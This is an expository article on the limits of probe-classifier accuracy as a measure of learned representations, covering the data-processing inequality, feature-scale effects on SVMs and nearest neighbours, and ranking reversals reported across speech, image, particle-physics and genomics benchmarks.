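# The limits of classifier accuracy as a measure of learned representations

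## How a classifier is used to score a representation

In representation learning, a branch of machine learning, a model called an encoder turns raw inputs, such as photographs, sentences or heart recordings, into lists of numbers that make later tasks easier. The list for an input is its representation, and each number is a feature. Some encoders learn from labelled data, but many now learn from unlabelled data through a substitute task, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. Training on a substitute task does not directly show whether the features are good. Nozawa and Sato (2022) point out in *Evaluation Methods for Representation Learning* that no known unsupervised objective guarantees good performance on later tasks when it is minimised. They cite experiments in which a lower loss on the substitute task did not bring better accuracy on ImageNet, a large set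 of labelled photographs.

To score a representation, researchers train a simple classifier on its features for a labelled task and report the classifier's accuracy on new examples. This accuracy has become the usual measure of a representation's quality. But it also depends on the classifier's inductive biases, the number of features, noise in the data and the number of labelled examples, and each of these can change which of two representations scores higher.

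### The procedure

The evaluation runs in four steps.

1. The evaluator freezes the encoder $\phi$. Its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. The encoder runs once over every labelled input $x_i$ and outputs the frozen features $z_i = \phi(x_i)$, a list of $d$ numbers.
3. The evaluator trains a classifier, the probe, on $n$ labelled examples $(z_i, y_i)$. The probe has no access to the raw inputs.
4. The evaluator runs the trained probe on separate test examples and reports the share that it classifies correctly.

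A typical version appears in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), a paper on a loss function for training encoders. The probe trains for 100 passes on 80 per cent of the labelled training data, with the other 20 per cent used for validation, and is then evaluated on the test set. Each encoder's accuracy is the average over five runs of this procedure.

This procedure keeps the encoder frozen, whereas fine-tuning continues to train it together with the classifier. Fine-tuning usually reaches higher accuracy, according to Nozawa and Sato, but it takes more computation and changes the encoder being evaluated.

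An evaluator must choose where in a network to read the representation, since features can be taken from any of its layers. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) compares reading points inside vision and language models, using more than 144,000 linear-probe evaluations. On 18 image datasets, the best reading point beat the usual one, the final layer's output, by an average of 4.4 percentage points for one encoder (ViT) and 1.7 for another of the same size (DINOv3). These gains are upper bounds because the best point was chosen using test accuracy.

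### The usual probes

A linear probe predicts from a weighted sum of the features. One such probe is the linear support vector machine (SVM). For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of $-1$ or $+1$, it chooses weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - y_i(w\cdot z_i + b)\bigr)$$

and then predicts the sign of $w\cdot z + b$. The sum charges for every training example that lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The term in front favours small weights, which amounts to a wide gap between the classes, since the margin has width $2/\lVert w\rVert$. The setting $C$ weighs the two against each other: a large $C$ makes training errors expensive, a small $C$ accepts more of them for the sake of a simpler boundary. A penalty of this kind is called regularisation. The evaluator sets its strength, and both that choice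 and the scale of the features affect the score.

Most recent papers use logistic regression as their linear probe. It computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities, $\hat y = \mathrm{softmax}(Wz + b)$, where softmax makes the values positive and scales them to add up to 1. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log$ of the probability the probe gives to the correct class. *TransECG-SSL* (2026) applies this formula to heartbeats, each encoded as 128 numbers.

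A nearest-neighbour probe has no weights to train. It stores the labelled features, finds the $k$ stored examples closest to a new one, and predicts its label by a vote among them. *Contrastive Latent Representation Learning with Denoising Score Matching* (Marouani, Bartosh and Naesseth, 2026) uses $k = 20$ with a weighted vote.

A small neural network adds one or a few nonlinear layers before the final weighted sum, so it can respond to combinations of features. In *Learning Deep Representations by Mutual Information Estimation and Maximization*, Hjelm, Fedorov and colleagues (2018) trained both a linear SVM and a small network with 200 hidden units to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. Using the 64 features of one of their encoders, the SVM classified 39.6 per cent of test images correctly and the small network 54.6 per cent.

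### From recognition systems to measuring instruments

Around 2010, the classifier trained on learned features was simply the last part of a recognition system. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, learned features from unlabelled image patches, summed them over the four quarters of each image, and trained a linear SVM on the sums. They set its regularisation by cross-validation and reported 79.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, tested whether features from a deep network trained with labels on one large set of recognition tasks could be used for new ones. Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, then trained linear SVMs on 4,096 features from one layer of such a network and got strong results in scene recognition, fine-grained recognition and attribute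 detection. Accuracy needed little interpretation in this work, because the goal was a recogniser and accuracy measured how well it recognised things.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a network. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers. They used the probes' accuracy to assess the features in each layer and did not intend to deploy the probes themselves.

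The practice is still standard in late 2026. Odonnat and colleagues call linear probing "a standard way to evaluate representations", and Marouani and colleagues judge a new training method by linear-probe and nearest-neighbour accuracy on frozen features. In *IConE*, Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) rank encoders for biomedical images by linear probing. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) uses it to compare two language encoders on five GLUE tasks. *From Objectives to Applications* (2026) reports that frozen linear probing remains widespread in audio, particularly in the SUPERB and HEAR benchmarks.

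### Three claims from one number

People conclude from such a score that the features contain information about the label, that a classifier can easily use this information, or that the representation will be useful in later work. They often conclude all three at once. *Morphology classification for galaxies in the Kilo Degree Survey* (2026) calls test accuracy "a direct proxy for the quality of the extracted features", a phrase that leaves open what quality means. Alain and Bengio write that their probes measure only linear separability, which concerns how easily a classifier can use the information. A few pages later, they describe probing as a way to ask whether information about some factor is "present".

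*Evaluating self-supervised echocardiographic representations across downstream extraction strategies* (2026) distinguishes more clearly than most papers between whether information is present in a representation and how easily it can be extracted. A linear probe tests whether the left ventricle of the heart is directly separable in ultrasound features, and a small nonlinear decoder tests whether the same features contain more information than a linear probe can recover.

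Whether a representation will be useful in later work depends on how it performs on other data. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, separate the evaluation of a representation from its deployment, where the task and the supply of labels may both differ. Marouani and colleagues trained encoders on CIFAR-10 by five methods with the same optimiser, and their results show how rankings can change between datasets. LeJEPA had the best linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, 89.7 per cent, but the worst on DTD, a collection of texture photographs, with 27.0 per cent. BYOL was third on CIFAR-10 with 89.0 per cent and best on DTD with 31.4 per cent. Marouani and colleagues conclude that transfer follows in-domain accuracy, which fits the comparison between their new method and the established SimCLR but not the one between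 LeJEPA and BYOL. This is only modest evidence, because the gaps on CIFAR-10 are under a percentage point and each figure averages three runs, but many papers report leads of that size as progress.

It helps to write out everything that the score depends on. Whitney and colleagues treat a quality measure as a function of the representation, the data distribution, the probing algorithm and the settings of the method. For accuracy, let $\mathcal{A}$ be the learning algorithm with all its settings, $\mathcal{D}$ the task (the joint distribution of inputs and labels), and $T_n$ a random training set of $n$ labelled examples. The expected score is then

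$$S(\phi, \mathcal{A}, n, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{T_n}\Bigl[\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl(\hat h(\phi(x)) = y\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \hat h = \mathcal{A}(\phi(T_n)),$$

where $\phi(T_n)$ is the training set with each input replaced by its features. A published accuracy estimates $S$ from one or a few training sets and a finite test set. At 90 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images, the test set alone brings a standard error of 0.3 points.

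An experimenter who holds $\mathcal{A}$, $n$ and $\mathcal{D}$ fixed can attribute a difference in $S$ to the representation, but only for those choices. "Representation A is better than representation B" is a much stronger claim because it doesn't specify those choices, so it is true only if the ranking stays the same when they change.

### Why accuracy is not information content

The claim that features contain information about the label has an exact form. The mutual information $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about the label $Y$, in bits, that comes from knowing the features $Z$. An encoder computes $Z = \phi(X)$ from the input $X$ and nothing else. Splitting the information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $Y$ in two ways gives

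$$I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y\mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

The term $I(Z;Y\mid X)$ is zero, because someone who has the input learns nothing more from a function of it. The term $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ cannot be negative. Hence

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

A representation cannot contain more information about the label than the input it was computed from, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If the encoding is reversible, the same argument applies to the reverse step, so the input and the representation contain the same amount of information about the label.

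A probe can be more accurate on a representation than on the raw pixels it was computed from. In an experiment by Alain and Bengio on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's test error from 8 per cent to 2. Those layers cannot have added information about the digits, so accuracy does not measure information content. If it did, raw pixels would never score worse than a representation of them, and there would be little point in learning one.

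As a four-point example, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the label be the product $x_1x_2$.

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | Label $x_1x_2$ | Recoded $(x_1, x_1x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(+1, +1)$ | $+1$ | $(+1, +1)$ |
| $(+1, -1)$ | $-1$ | $(+1, -1)$ |
| $(-1, +1)$ | $-1$ | $(-1, -1)$ |
| $(-1, -1)$ | $+1$ | $(-1, +1)$ |

No linear threshold classifies all four points correctly. It would need $w\cdot x + b$ to be positive at $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and adding those two conditions gives $2b > 0$. It would also need $w\cdot x + b$ to be negative at the other two points, which gives $2b < 0$. A threshold that predicts $+1$ only when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ gets three of the four right, misclassifying only $(-1,-1)$.

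Recoding each point as $(x_1, x_1x_2)$ is reversible, since multiplying the two new numbers returns $x_2$. The label carries one bit, and both versions of the features determine it completely, so each has one bit of mutual information with the label. But accuracy rises from 75 to 100 per cent, because a threshold at zero on the second new feature classifies all four points correctly.

A linear SVM does worse than the best threshold on the original points. Its error sum there is at least 4 for any weights, and zero weights already achieve 4, so the penalty on the weights pushes them to zero. The SVM then gives all four points the same label, which is correct for two of them. On the recoded points, the same SVM classifies all four correctly for every positive $C$. A nearest-neighbour probe with all four points in its training set would have the same perfect accuracy on both versions.

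Evaluators sometimes recode a representation themselves before giving it to the classifier. For tasks on pairs of sentences, the probe in *Predict and Reconstruct* receives the two sentence vectors, their absolute difference, and their feature-by-feature product. A linear classifier could not compute that product from the two vectors, so some of the accuracy may come from the added product rather than from the encoder.

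Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) ran the equivalent experiment on images in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*. They fed the top halves of handwritten digits to encoders that are reversible by construction, and so preserve all the information in the input whatever their weights. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached about 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose above that level when they trained the encoder in the ordinary way, and fell below it when they trained the same architecture to make the classifier's task hard. In a thought experiment, they suggest that a linear classifier would probably do worse on the bits of a losslessly compressed image file than on the pixels, even though the file holds the same information.

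*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the vectors of the encoder BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic label as the sentence itself, on the mild assumption that no two embeddings coincide. We therefore don't need to train a probe to find out whether the information is present. The paper's measurements also show how far a trained probe's estimate can be from the true quantity. They compare BERT with fastText, whose vector for a word ignores the sentence around it and so, by the data-processing inequality, cannot contain more information than BERT's about the word's part of speech. Yet for Turkish, the estimated remaining uncertainty was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, which wrongly implies that fastText's vectors contain more. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning from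 a finite training set.

Probes mostly err by underestimating how much information the features contain about the labels. If a probe predicts labels well on fresh data, the features do contain information about them, and the probe's cross-entropy gives a lower bound on how much. But a probe may predict poorly because of its own limitations, even when the information is present. Hjelm and colleagues warn that linear separability will not reveal high mutual information when the features are entangled.

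Researchers disagree about what to do about this. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound, and they leave "ease of extraction" for others to define. *Conditional probing* (2021) starts from the same inequality but concludes that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. It treats the form of the probe as a hypothesis about how the features encode the label, so changing the probe changes the question being tested. This view fits better with why people train encoders. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the point with encrypted text, where decryption adds no information in the classical sense but makes the label far easier to predict.

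## How the choice of classifier changes which representation wins

In the four-point example, recoding the features helped a linear SVM but made no difference to a nearest-neighbour probe. Changing the probe reverses a ranking when the lower-ranked representation gains enough accuracy relative to the other to overtake it, which depends on how well each representation fits the probe's assumptions.

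### What each probe assumes

A linear probe assumes that a flat surface, such as a line for two features or a plane for three, can separate the classes. Logistic regression also assumes that the class probabilities follow its softmax formula.

A nearest-neighbour probe relies on nearby examples usually sharing a label. It has no weights, so it cannot ignore a feature. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, a feature with ten times the standard deviation of another contributes a hundred times as much to the average squared distance, even if it is unrelated to the label.

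A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it tends to do better on representations in which single features are informative. If the label depends on whether $z_1 + z_2$ is positive, a linear probe needs one boundary, but a tree has to approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase. Evaluators often use gradient-boosted trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors left by earlier ones.

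A penalty on the weights adds a preference for features with large values, because these need only small weights to influence the prediction.

Rescaling one feature or rotating the whole set of features is reversible and does not affect whether a plane can separate the classes. Some probes are still sensitive to these changes, as their definitions imply. The last row of the table is linear discriminant analysis, a linear probe that models the classes as Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

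| Probe | Works well when | Rescaling one feature | Rotating all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a penalty on squared weights | a plane separates the classes | can change predictions | no effect |
| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | nearby examples share a label | can change predictions | no effect |
| Decision trees | single features are informative | no effect | can change predictions |
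| Linear discriminant analysis | classes are Gaussian with equal covariance | no effect | no effect |

A small neural network is harder to place in this table because many boundaries fit its training data. The one it learns depends on its size, optimiser and how long it trains.

### A worked example of feature scale

Take two classes of equal size, with labels $y = \pm 1$, and a representation with two features. Feature 1 equals $a\,y$ for some positive $a$, so its sign is always right. Feature 2 equals $y$ on 80 per cent of examples and $-y$ on the rest. For $n$ training examples in exactly these proportions, a linear SVM without an intercept (the offset $b$) minimises

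$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2) + Cn\bigl[0.8\max(0,\,1 - aw_1 - w_2) + 0.2\max(0,\,1 - aw_1 + w_2)\bigr].$$

When $Cn$ is small, the weights are small as well, every example lies inside the margin, and both maxima are positive. Setting the derivatives to zero then gives

$$w_1 = Cn\,a, \qquad w_2 = Cn\,(0.8 - 0.2) = 0.6\,Cn.$$

The SVM classifies an example correctly when $y(w\cdot z)$ is positive. This quantity equals $aw_1 + w_2$ when feature 2 is right and $aw_1 - w_2$ when feature 2 is wrong.

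| $a$ | $Cn$ | Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | $y(w\cdot z)$, feature 2 right | $y(w\cdot z)$, feature 2 wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.30) | 0.425 | −0.175 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.50, 0.30) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 or more | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Feature 1 determines the label in all three rows. In the first row, the less reliable feature outweighs it in the SVM's decision because feature 1 has small values. To contribute an amount $v$ to the decision, feature 1 needs a weight of $v/a$, which adds $v^2/(2a^2)$ to the penalty. Halving $a$ therefore quadruples the penalty for the same contribution. At $Cn = 0.5$, feature 1 outweighs the other feature only if $a^2 > 0.6$, or $a$ is above about 0.77.

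A larger $C$ raises the penalty on training errors until it outweighs the penalty on the larger weights needed to avoid them. With $a = 0.5$, accuracy reaches 100 per cent once $Cn$ exceeds 3.75, and from $Cn = 10$ the SVM gives feature 2 zero weight.

Changing $C$ can reverse a ranking. Suppose another representation has a single feature that equals $y$ on 90 per cent of examples and $-y$ on the others. The SVM scores 90 per cent on it for every positive $C$. On the two-feature representation with $a = 0.5$, the SVM scores 80 per cent at $Cn = 0.5$ and 100 per cent above $Cn = 3.75$. Whatever the value of $C$, the one-feature representation carries 0.53 bits of information about the label and the two-feature representation carries one bit. Choosing $C$ on held-out examples would rank the two correctly here, although wrong labels can lead to a poor choice of $C$.

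A nearest-neighbour classifier has the same weakness. Suppose the training set contains 25 examples of each class, feature 2 is wrong on five of each, and the 20 nearest neighbours vote. When $a = 0.5$, a positive test example on which feature 2 is wrong lies at $(0.5, -1)$. Five of its neighbours are the positive examples at the same point, but the other 15 are negative examples at $(-0.5, -1)$, so it is misclassified. Accuracy is again 80 per cent. If $a$ is greater than 1, the remaining positive examples are closer than the negative ones, and accuracy is 100 per cent. A decision tree classifies every example correctly at any scale by splitting feature 1 at zero.

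A common remedy is to standardise the features, which means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, this makes $a$ irrelevant. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* (2026) standardises features before its linear probe so that one learning rate can work for all models. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) does so before logistic regression with $C = 1$. However, standardising replaces one assumption with another, because it treats every feature as equally important beforehand, including features that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise.

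### Loss functions and optimisers

Two linear probes can also disagree because they minimise different losses. *Symmetries, Safety, and Self-Supervision* (Dillon, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2021) compared two representations of jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. One was JetCLR, the paper's own encoder, which learns 1,000 features without labels. The other was a set of 1,000 energy flow polynomials, which physicists compute from the particles' angles and momenta. The task was to distinguish jets produced by top quarks from ordinary ones.

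Four linear probes were trained on each representation, with ten-fold cross-validation. Each figure below is the total number of ordinary jets divided by the number that the probe mistakes for top-quark jets, when the probe keeps half of the real top-quark jets. Higher figures are better.

| Linear probe | Energy flow polynomials | JetCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93 | 181 |
| SVM | 88 | 130 |
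| SVM with squared errors | 100 | 169 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 165 | 133 |

JetCLR wins under three probes but loses under the fourth, discriminant analysis. Dillon and colleagues attribute the loss to the probe's assumption that classes are Gaussian, which JetCLR's features violate because training spreads them evenly over a sphere. This does not explain why the polynomials improve so much under the same probe. They may improve because discriminant analysis is insensitive to the scale of the features, but the experiment did not test this.

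The size of the reversal is uncertain. When the same team retrained JetCLR with different shares of top-quark jets in its unlabelled data, its score under logistic regression varied between 146 and 181 without a clear trend. That range is about as wide as the polynomials' 32-point lead under discriminant analysis. The polynomials' overall change, from 88 points behind JetCLR under logistic regression to 32 ahead under discriminant analysis, is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. JetCLR still leads, by 181 to 165, if each representation gets the linear probe that suits it best.

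Dillon and colleagues found that when the classifier had less expressive power, the results depended much more on the inductive biases of the loss function and the optimisation. Evaluators often choose a linear probe because they expect the opposite, that a simple classifier will contribute little of its own.

Logistic regression and the linear SVM are convex problems, so any standard optimiser run to completion reaches the same minimum. But many evaluators stop after a fixed number of passes, which has much the same effect as a strong penalty. In the worked example with $a = 0.5$, suppose we remove the penalty and run gradient descent from zero on the average error term. While all examples lie inside the margin, each step of size 0.1 adds $0.1 \times (0.5, 0.6)$ to the weights. After five steps the weights are $(0.25, 0.30)$, which is the SVM's solution at $Cn = 0.5$ and gives the same 80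 per cent accuracy.

### Why features that are easy to compute have an advantage

The value of $a$ in the example was arbitrary, but in a trained encoder it depends partly on how hard the feature was to compute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two properties of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. They call these properties "features", although each is spread over many of the numbers that the network computes.

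The networks classified both properties perfectly on held-out data, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the last layer before the output. A plot of the two directions with the most variance showed only the easy property. When Lampinen and colleagues kept just those two directions, the network still classified the easy property perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. The hard property needed at least four directions. Training on the hard property first reduced the difference in variance but did not eliminate it.

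They then trained new classifiers on these frozen features. The new label agreed with the easy property and the hard one equally often, so a classifier could rely on either. To find out which it used, they tested it on data where the two properties were no longer correlated. The classifiers relied on both properties about equally when these were weakly related to the label, but increasingly favoured the easy one as the relation became stronger. Linear and nonlinear classifiers behaved alike, so a more flexible classifier did not remove the preference.

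This experiment shows how a ranking of encoders could go wrong, although it did not rank any itself. Two encoders may compute the same properties equally well but score differently on a task, depending on which property takes up more variance in each. The simpler property isn't always represented more strongly. In one experiment with images, networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

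### Trees, logistic regression and disentanglement

Whether a probe uses features singly or in weighted sums matters especially for disentangled representations, which keep each underlying factor of an image, such as an object's colour or size, in a separate feature. Supporters expect these representations to reduce the number of labels needed for later learning.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used learned features to predict the known factors from which images were generated, once with logistic regression and once with gradient-boosted trees. It then divided the accuracy from 100 training examples by the accuracy from 10,000. With trees, models that scored higher on two measures of disentanglement kept more of their accuracy on the dataset Shapes3D, and to some extent on Cars3D. They showed no such advantage with logistic regression. This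 is consistent with the table of assumptions, since a tree benefits when a factor has its own feature, while a weighted sum can recover a factor that is spread over several. Across all datasets, higher disentanglement scores brought no reliable benefit with either classifier.

Different probes sometimes agree. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) repeated the test on encoders with discrete features. Under logistic regression, only one measure of disentanglement, the mutual information gap, correlated with better use of few labels on all six datasets, and the results with trees mostly agreed. In *DCI-ES* (2022), disentanglement scores correlated only weakly with performance on later tasks when the probes were small neural networks.

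The choice of probe also affects measures of disentanglement. Several of these measures start from a table of how strongly each feature is related to each factor, and researchers fill in that table using trees, SVMs or estimates of mutual information. *A Sober Look* computed the same measures from all three kinds of table and found that the models' rankings generally differed, by an amount that depended on the dataset.

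The choice of classifier can influence conclusions that seem to have little to do with probes. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) tests whether disentangled representations lead to fairer predictions at equal accuracy. It measures accuracy with boosted trees, whose score is correlated with disentanglement.

### Nine speech encoders under two sets of probes

The most direct test of whether changing the probe changes the ranking of representations comes from speech research. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nine encoders trained on unlabelled recordings. Eight were the Base and Large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and Data2Vec, with about 95 million and 315 million parameters respectively. The ninth was DistilHuBERT, a compressed model with 23.5 million parameters.

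The study froze nine speech encoders and trained two different probes on each one for every task. The first set of probes followed SUPERB, the main benchmark for speech representations. The second set used architectures that do well on each task in the wider literature. Every probe received a weighted sum of the encoder's layers and learned the weights during training.

The last column below gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. A BiLSTM is a network that reads a sequence in both directions. Conformer and ContextNet are speech-recognition networks, while x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN are designed to identify speakers.

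| Task | First probe | Second probe | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, LibriSpeech | BiLSTM | Conformer | 0.97 |
| Speech recognition, Buckeye | BiLSTM | ContextNet | 0.56 |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | BiLSTM | small dense network | 0.62 |
| Speech recognition, Basque | BiLSTM | small dense network | 0.15 |
| Speaker verification | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.75 |
| Emotion recognition | time average, then linear | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.34 |
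| Intent classification | time average, then linear | BiLSTM, then linear | 0.66 |

The rank correlation of 0.34 for emotion recognition is probably too high. The published accuracies give a rank correlation of 0.22 and a linear correlation of 0.34, so the two values seem to have been swapped. With only nine encoders, all of these correlations are imprecise, and one must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The evidence that most rankings change is still strong, because the same result appears on six tasks with different pairs of probes.

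The exception is LibriSpeech, a collection of read English audiobooks, where a third probe ranked the encoders in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.98. Zaiem and colleagues suspect that the encoders are biased towards this task because their training data regularly includes LibriSpeech. The wider spread of scores probably also helps keep the order stable. With the first probe, the share of wrong words on the easier test set ranged from 3.1 to 14.0 per cent, while on emotion recognition seven of the nine encoders were within seven percentage points of one another. Small differences in how well a probe suits an encoder are enough to reorder scores this close.

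Changing the classifier altered some rankings enough to affect which encoder an engineer would choose. On Buckeye, a set of spontaneous conversations, WavLM Large ranked fourth with the BiLSTM and first with ContextNet. In emotion recognition, every Large encoder beat its Base version with the linear probe, but with ECAPA-TDNN, Base beat Large in every family except WavLM. HuBERT Base, for instance, rose from 67.5 to 78.2 per cent accuracy, while HuBERT Large rose only from 71.3 to 71.5. In intent classification, where the task is to identify what a user wants from a home assistant, the average gap between Base and Large shrank from 14.2 points to 3.3.

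A powerful probe might score well whatever the encoder contributes. To check this, Zaiem and colleagues also trained the probes on Mel spectrograms, a hand-designed representation of sound that uses no learned encoder.

| Task | Input | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classification, accuracy | Spectrogram | 12.6% | 42.3% |
| | Encoders, average | 62.1% | 79.0% |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | Spectrogram | 48.5% | 65.7% |
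| | Encoders, average | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Speaker verification, error rate | Spectrogram | 9.3% | 3.4% |
| | Encoders, average | 5.2% | 2.8% |

The encoders remain ahead on average, which suggests that the scores still reflect the representations. But their lead on emotion recognition falls from 19 points to 7, and in speaker verification with the second probe, HuBERT Large and Data2Vec Base do worse than the spectrogram. The larger probe accounts for a considerable part of the performance, so less of it depends on the encoder.

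### Image encoders from nearest neighbours to fine-tuning

Most recent image encoders are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and output a list of features for each one. Many also output a class token, an extra list that can summarise the whole image. A linear probe usually receives the class token or the average over patches. An attention-based, or attentive, probe receives all the patches and learns which of them to use. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are the feature lists of the patches, a simple version learns a query $u$ and computes

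$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u\cdot x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u\cdot x_j)}, \qquad \bar{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i x_i,$$

then applies a linear classifier to $\bar{x}$. Larger versions use many queries and transform the patches before adding them up.

*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) gives ImageNet accuracies for nearest neighbours, a linear probe, its own attentive probe with 32 or more queries, and fine-tuning. The five encoders below all have the ViT-B/16 architecture and were trained on ImageNet images.

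| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| BEiTv2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |

DINO ranks second with nearest neighbours and last after fine-tuning. It leads SimMIM by 61 points with nearest neighbours, 26 with the linear probe and 13 with the attentive probe, but trails it by one point after fine-tuning. This is because DINO trains its class token to summarise the image, whereas MAE and SimMIM learn to reconstruct hidden patches, which leaves useful information spread over many patches. The fine-tuning results come from each encoder's original publication, with different training recipes, so the one-point deficit means little, but differences in recipe can't explain the loss of a 61-point lead.

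*Attention, Please!* emphasises two other reversals, but both are weaker evidence. MAE overtakes BYOL under the attentive probe, but MAE is a vision transformer and BYOL is an older and smaller kind of network. CAPI trails CLIP by 0.8 points under the linear probe and leads by only 0.2 points under the attentive probe, 83.6 per cent to 83.4.

Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, for which they trained MAE and another encoder, I-JEPA, at the same small size. On ImageNet, I-JEPA scored higher than MAE with a linear probe (52.4 per cent to 49.8) but lower with an attentive probe (61.9 per cent to 66.4). On iNaturalist, a harder collection of plant and animal photographs, I-JEPA led by 0.6 points with the linear probe and trailed by 9.1 points with the attentive probe.

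Two evaluations can both use a "linear probe" but differ in protocol and result. For the large version of CAPI trained on ImageNet, Lowe and colleagues report a linear accuracy of 77.6 per cent, while *Attention, Please!* reports 81.5 per cent under a different linear protocol. This 3.9-point gap is larger than many of the leads that papers report for new methods. The attentive results from the same two sources differ by only 0.4 points.

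*geo-eval-harness* (2026) ranks many satellite-image encoders with both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear probe. The two rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.60, which means they order about one pair of models in five differently. The encoder Panopticon has an average rank of 5.9 under nearest neighbours and 13.1 under the linear probe, while a large SwinV2 model goes from 32.8 to 15.8. Even so, seven models are in the top ten under both.

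The best way to summarise an image also depends on the probe. The class token scored 0.6 points lower than the average over patches with a linear probe, but 4.4 points higher with nearest neighbours. *geo-eval-harness* also compared the ranking of ten models with frozen encoders to their rankings after further training of the encoders. The correlation was 0.82 with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 0.69 with full fine-tuning. This means that about four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order with LoRA, and about seven with full fine-tuning.

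### Where rankings hold

The strongest encoders often keep their lead when the classifier changes. In *Attention, Please!*, the large DINOv3 model comes first under all three frozen probes, although it leads SigLIP2 by only 0.1 points under the attentive probe. Among small models, Lowe and colleagues find DINOv2 ahead by wide margins, with 80.6 per cent under the linear probe and 81.5 per cent under the attentive one.

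*Less Is More* (2026), which compares ways of selecting satellite images for training, reaches largely the same conclusions with nearest neighbours as with linear probing. Every selected subset beat the full archive with both classifiers, but for one of the two training methods, the choice of classifier reversed the order of two subsets. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* reports that its nearest-neighbour conclusions were the same with 1, 5, 10 or 20 neighbours.

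The closest agreement comes from genomics. *GENEB* (2026) trained linear probes and small neural networks on the outputs of 11 DNA models for 13 tasks. Over all 143 combinations of model and task, the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.96. This figure partly reflects the tasks, since a hard task lowers every model's score under either probe. The correlation between the models' average scores, which avoids that problem, was 0.97. The ranking was less stable on regulatory tasks, where the models' scores were almost equal.

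These cases suggest that a ranking is likely to survive a change of classifier if the scores are far apart, or if the probes receive the same input and differ only in flexibility. In many of the large reversals in speech and vision, the more flexible probe also receives more of the encoder's output. Averaging over time or over patches permanently discards information, while an attentive probe or a BiLSTM works from the full sequence. Part of the apparent effect of the classifier therefore comes from a change in the representation being tested.

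### Simple or large probes

The usual argument for simple probes is that a probe that can learn a lot by itself may solve the task with little help from the encoder, so a high score reveals less about the features. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) makes this argument for its linear probes, which "impose a minimal inductive bias". Nonlinear probes raised the accuracies in its trials but did not change the conclusions.

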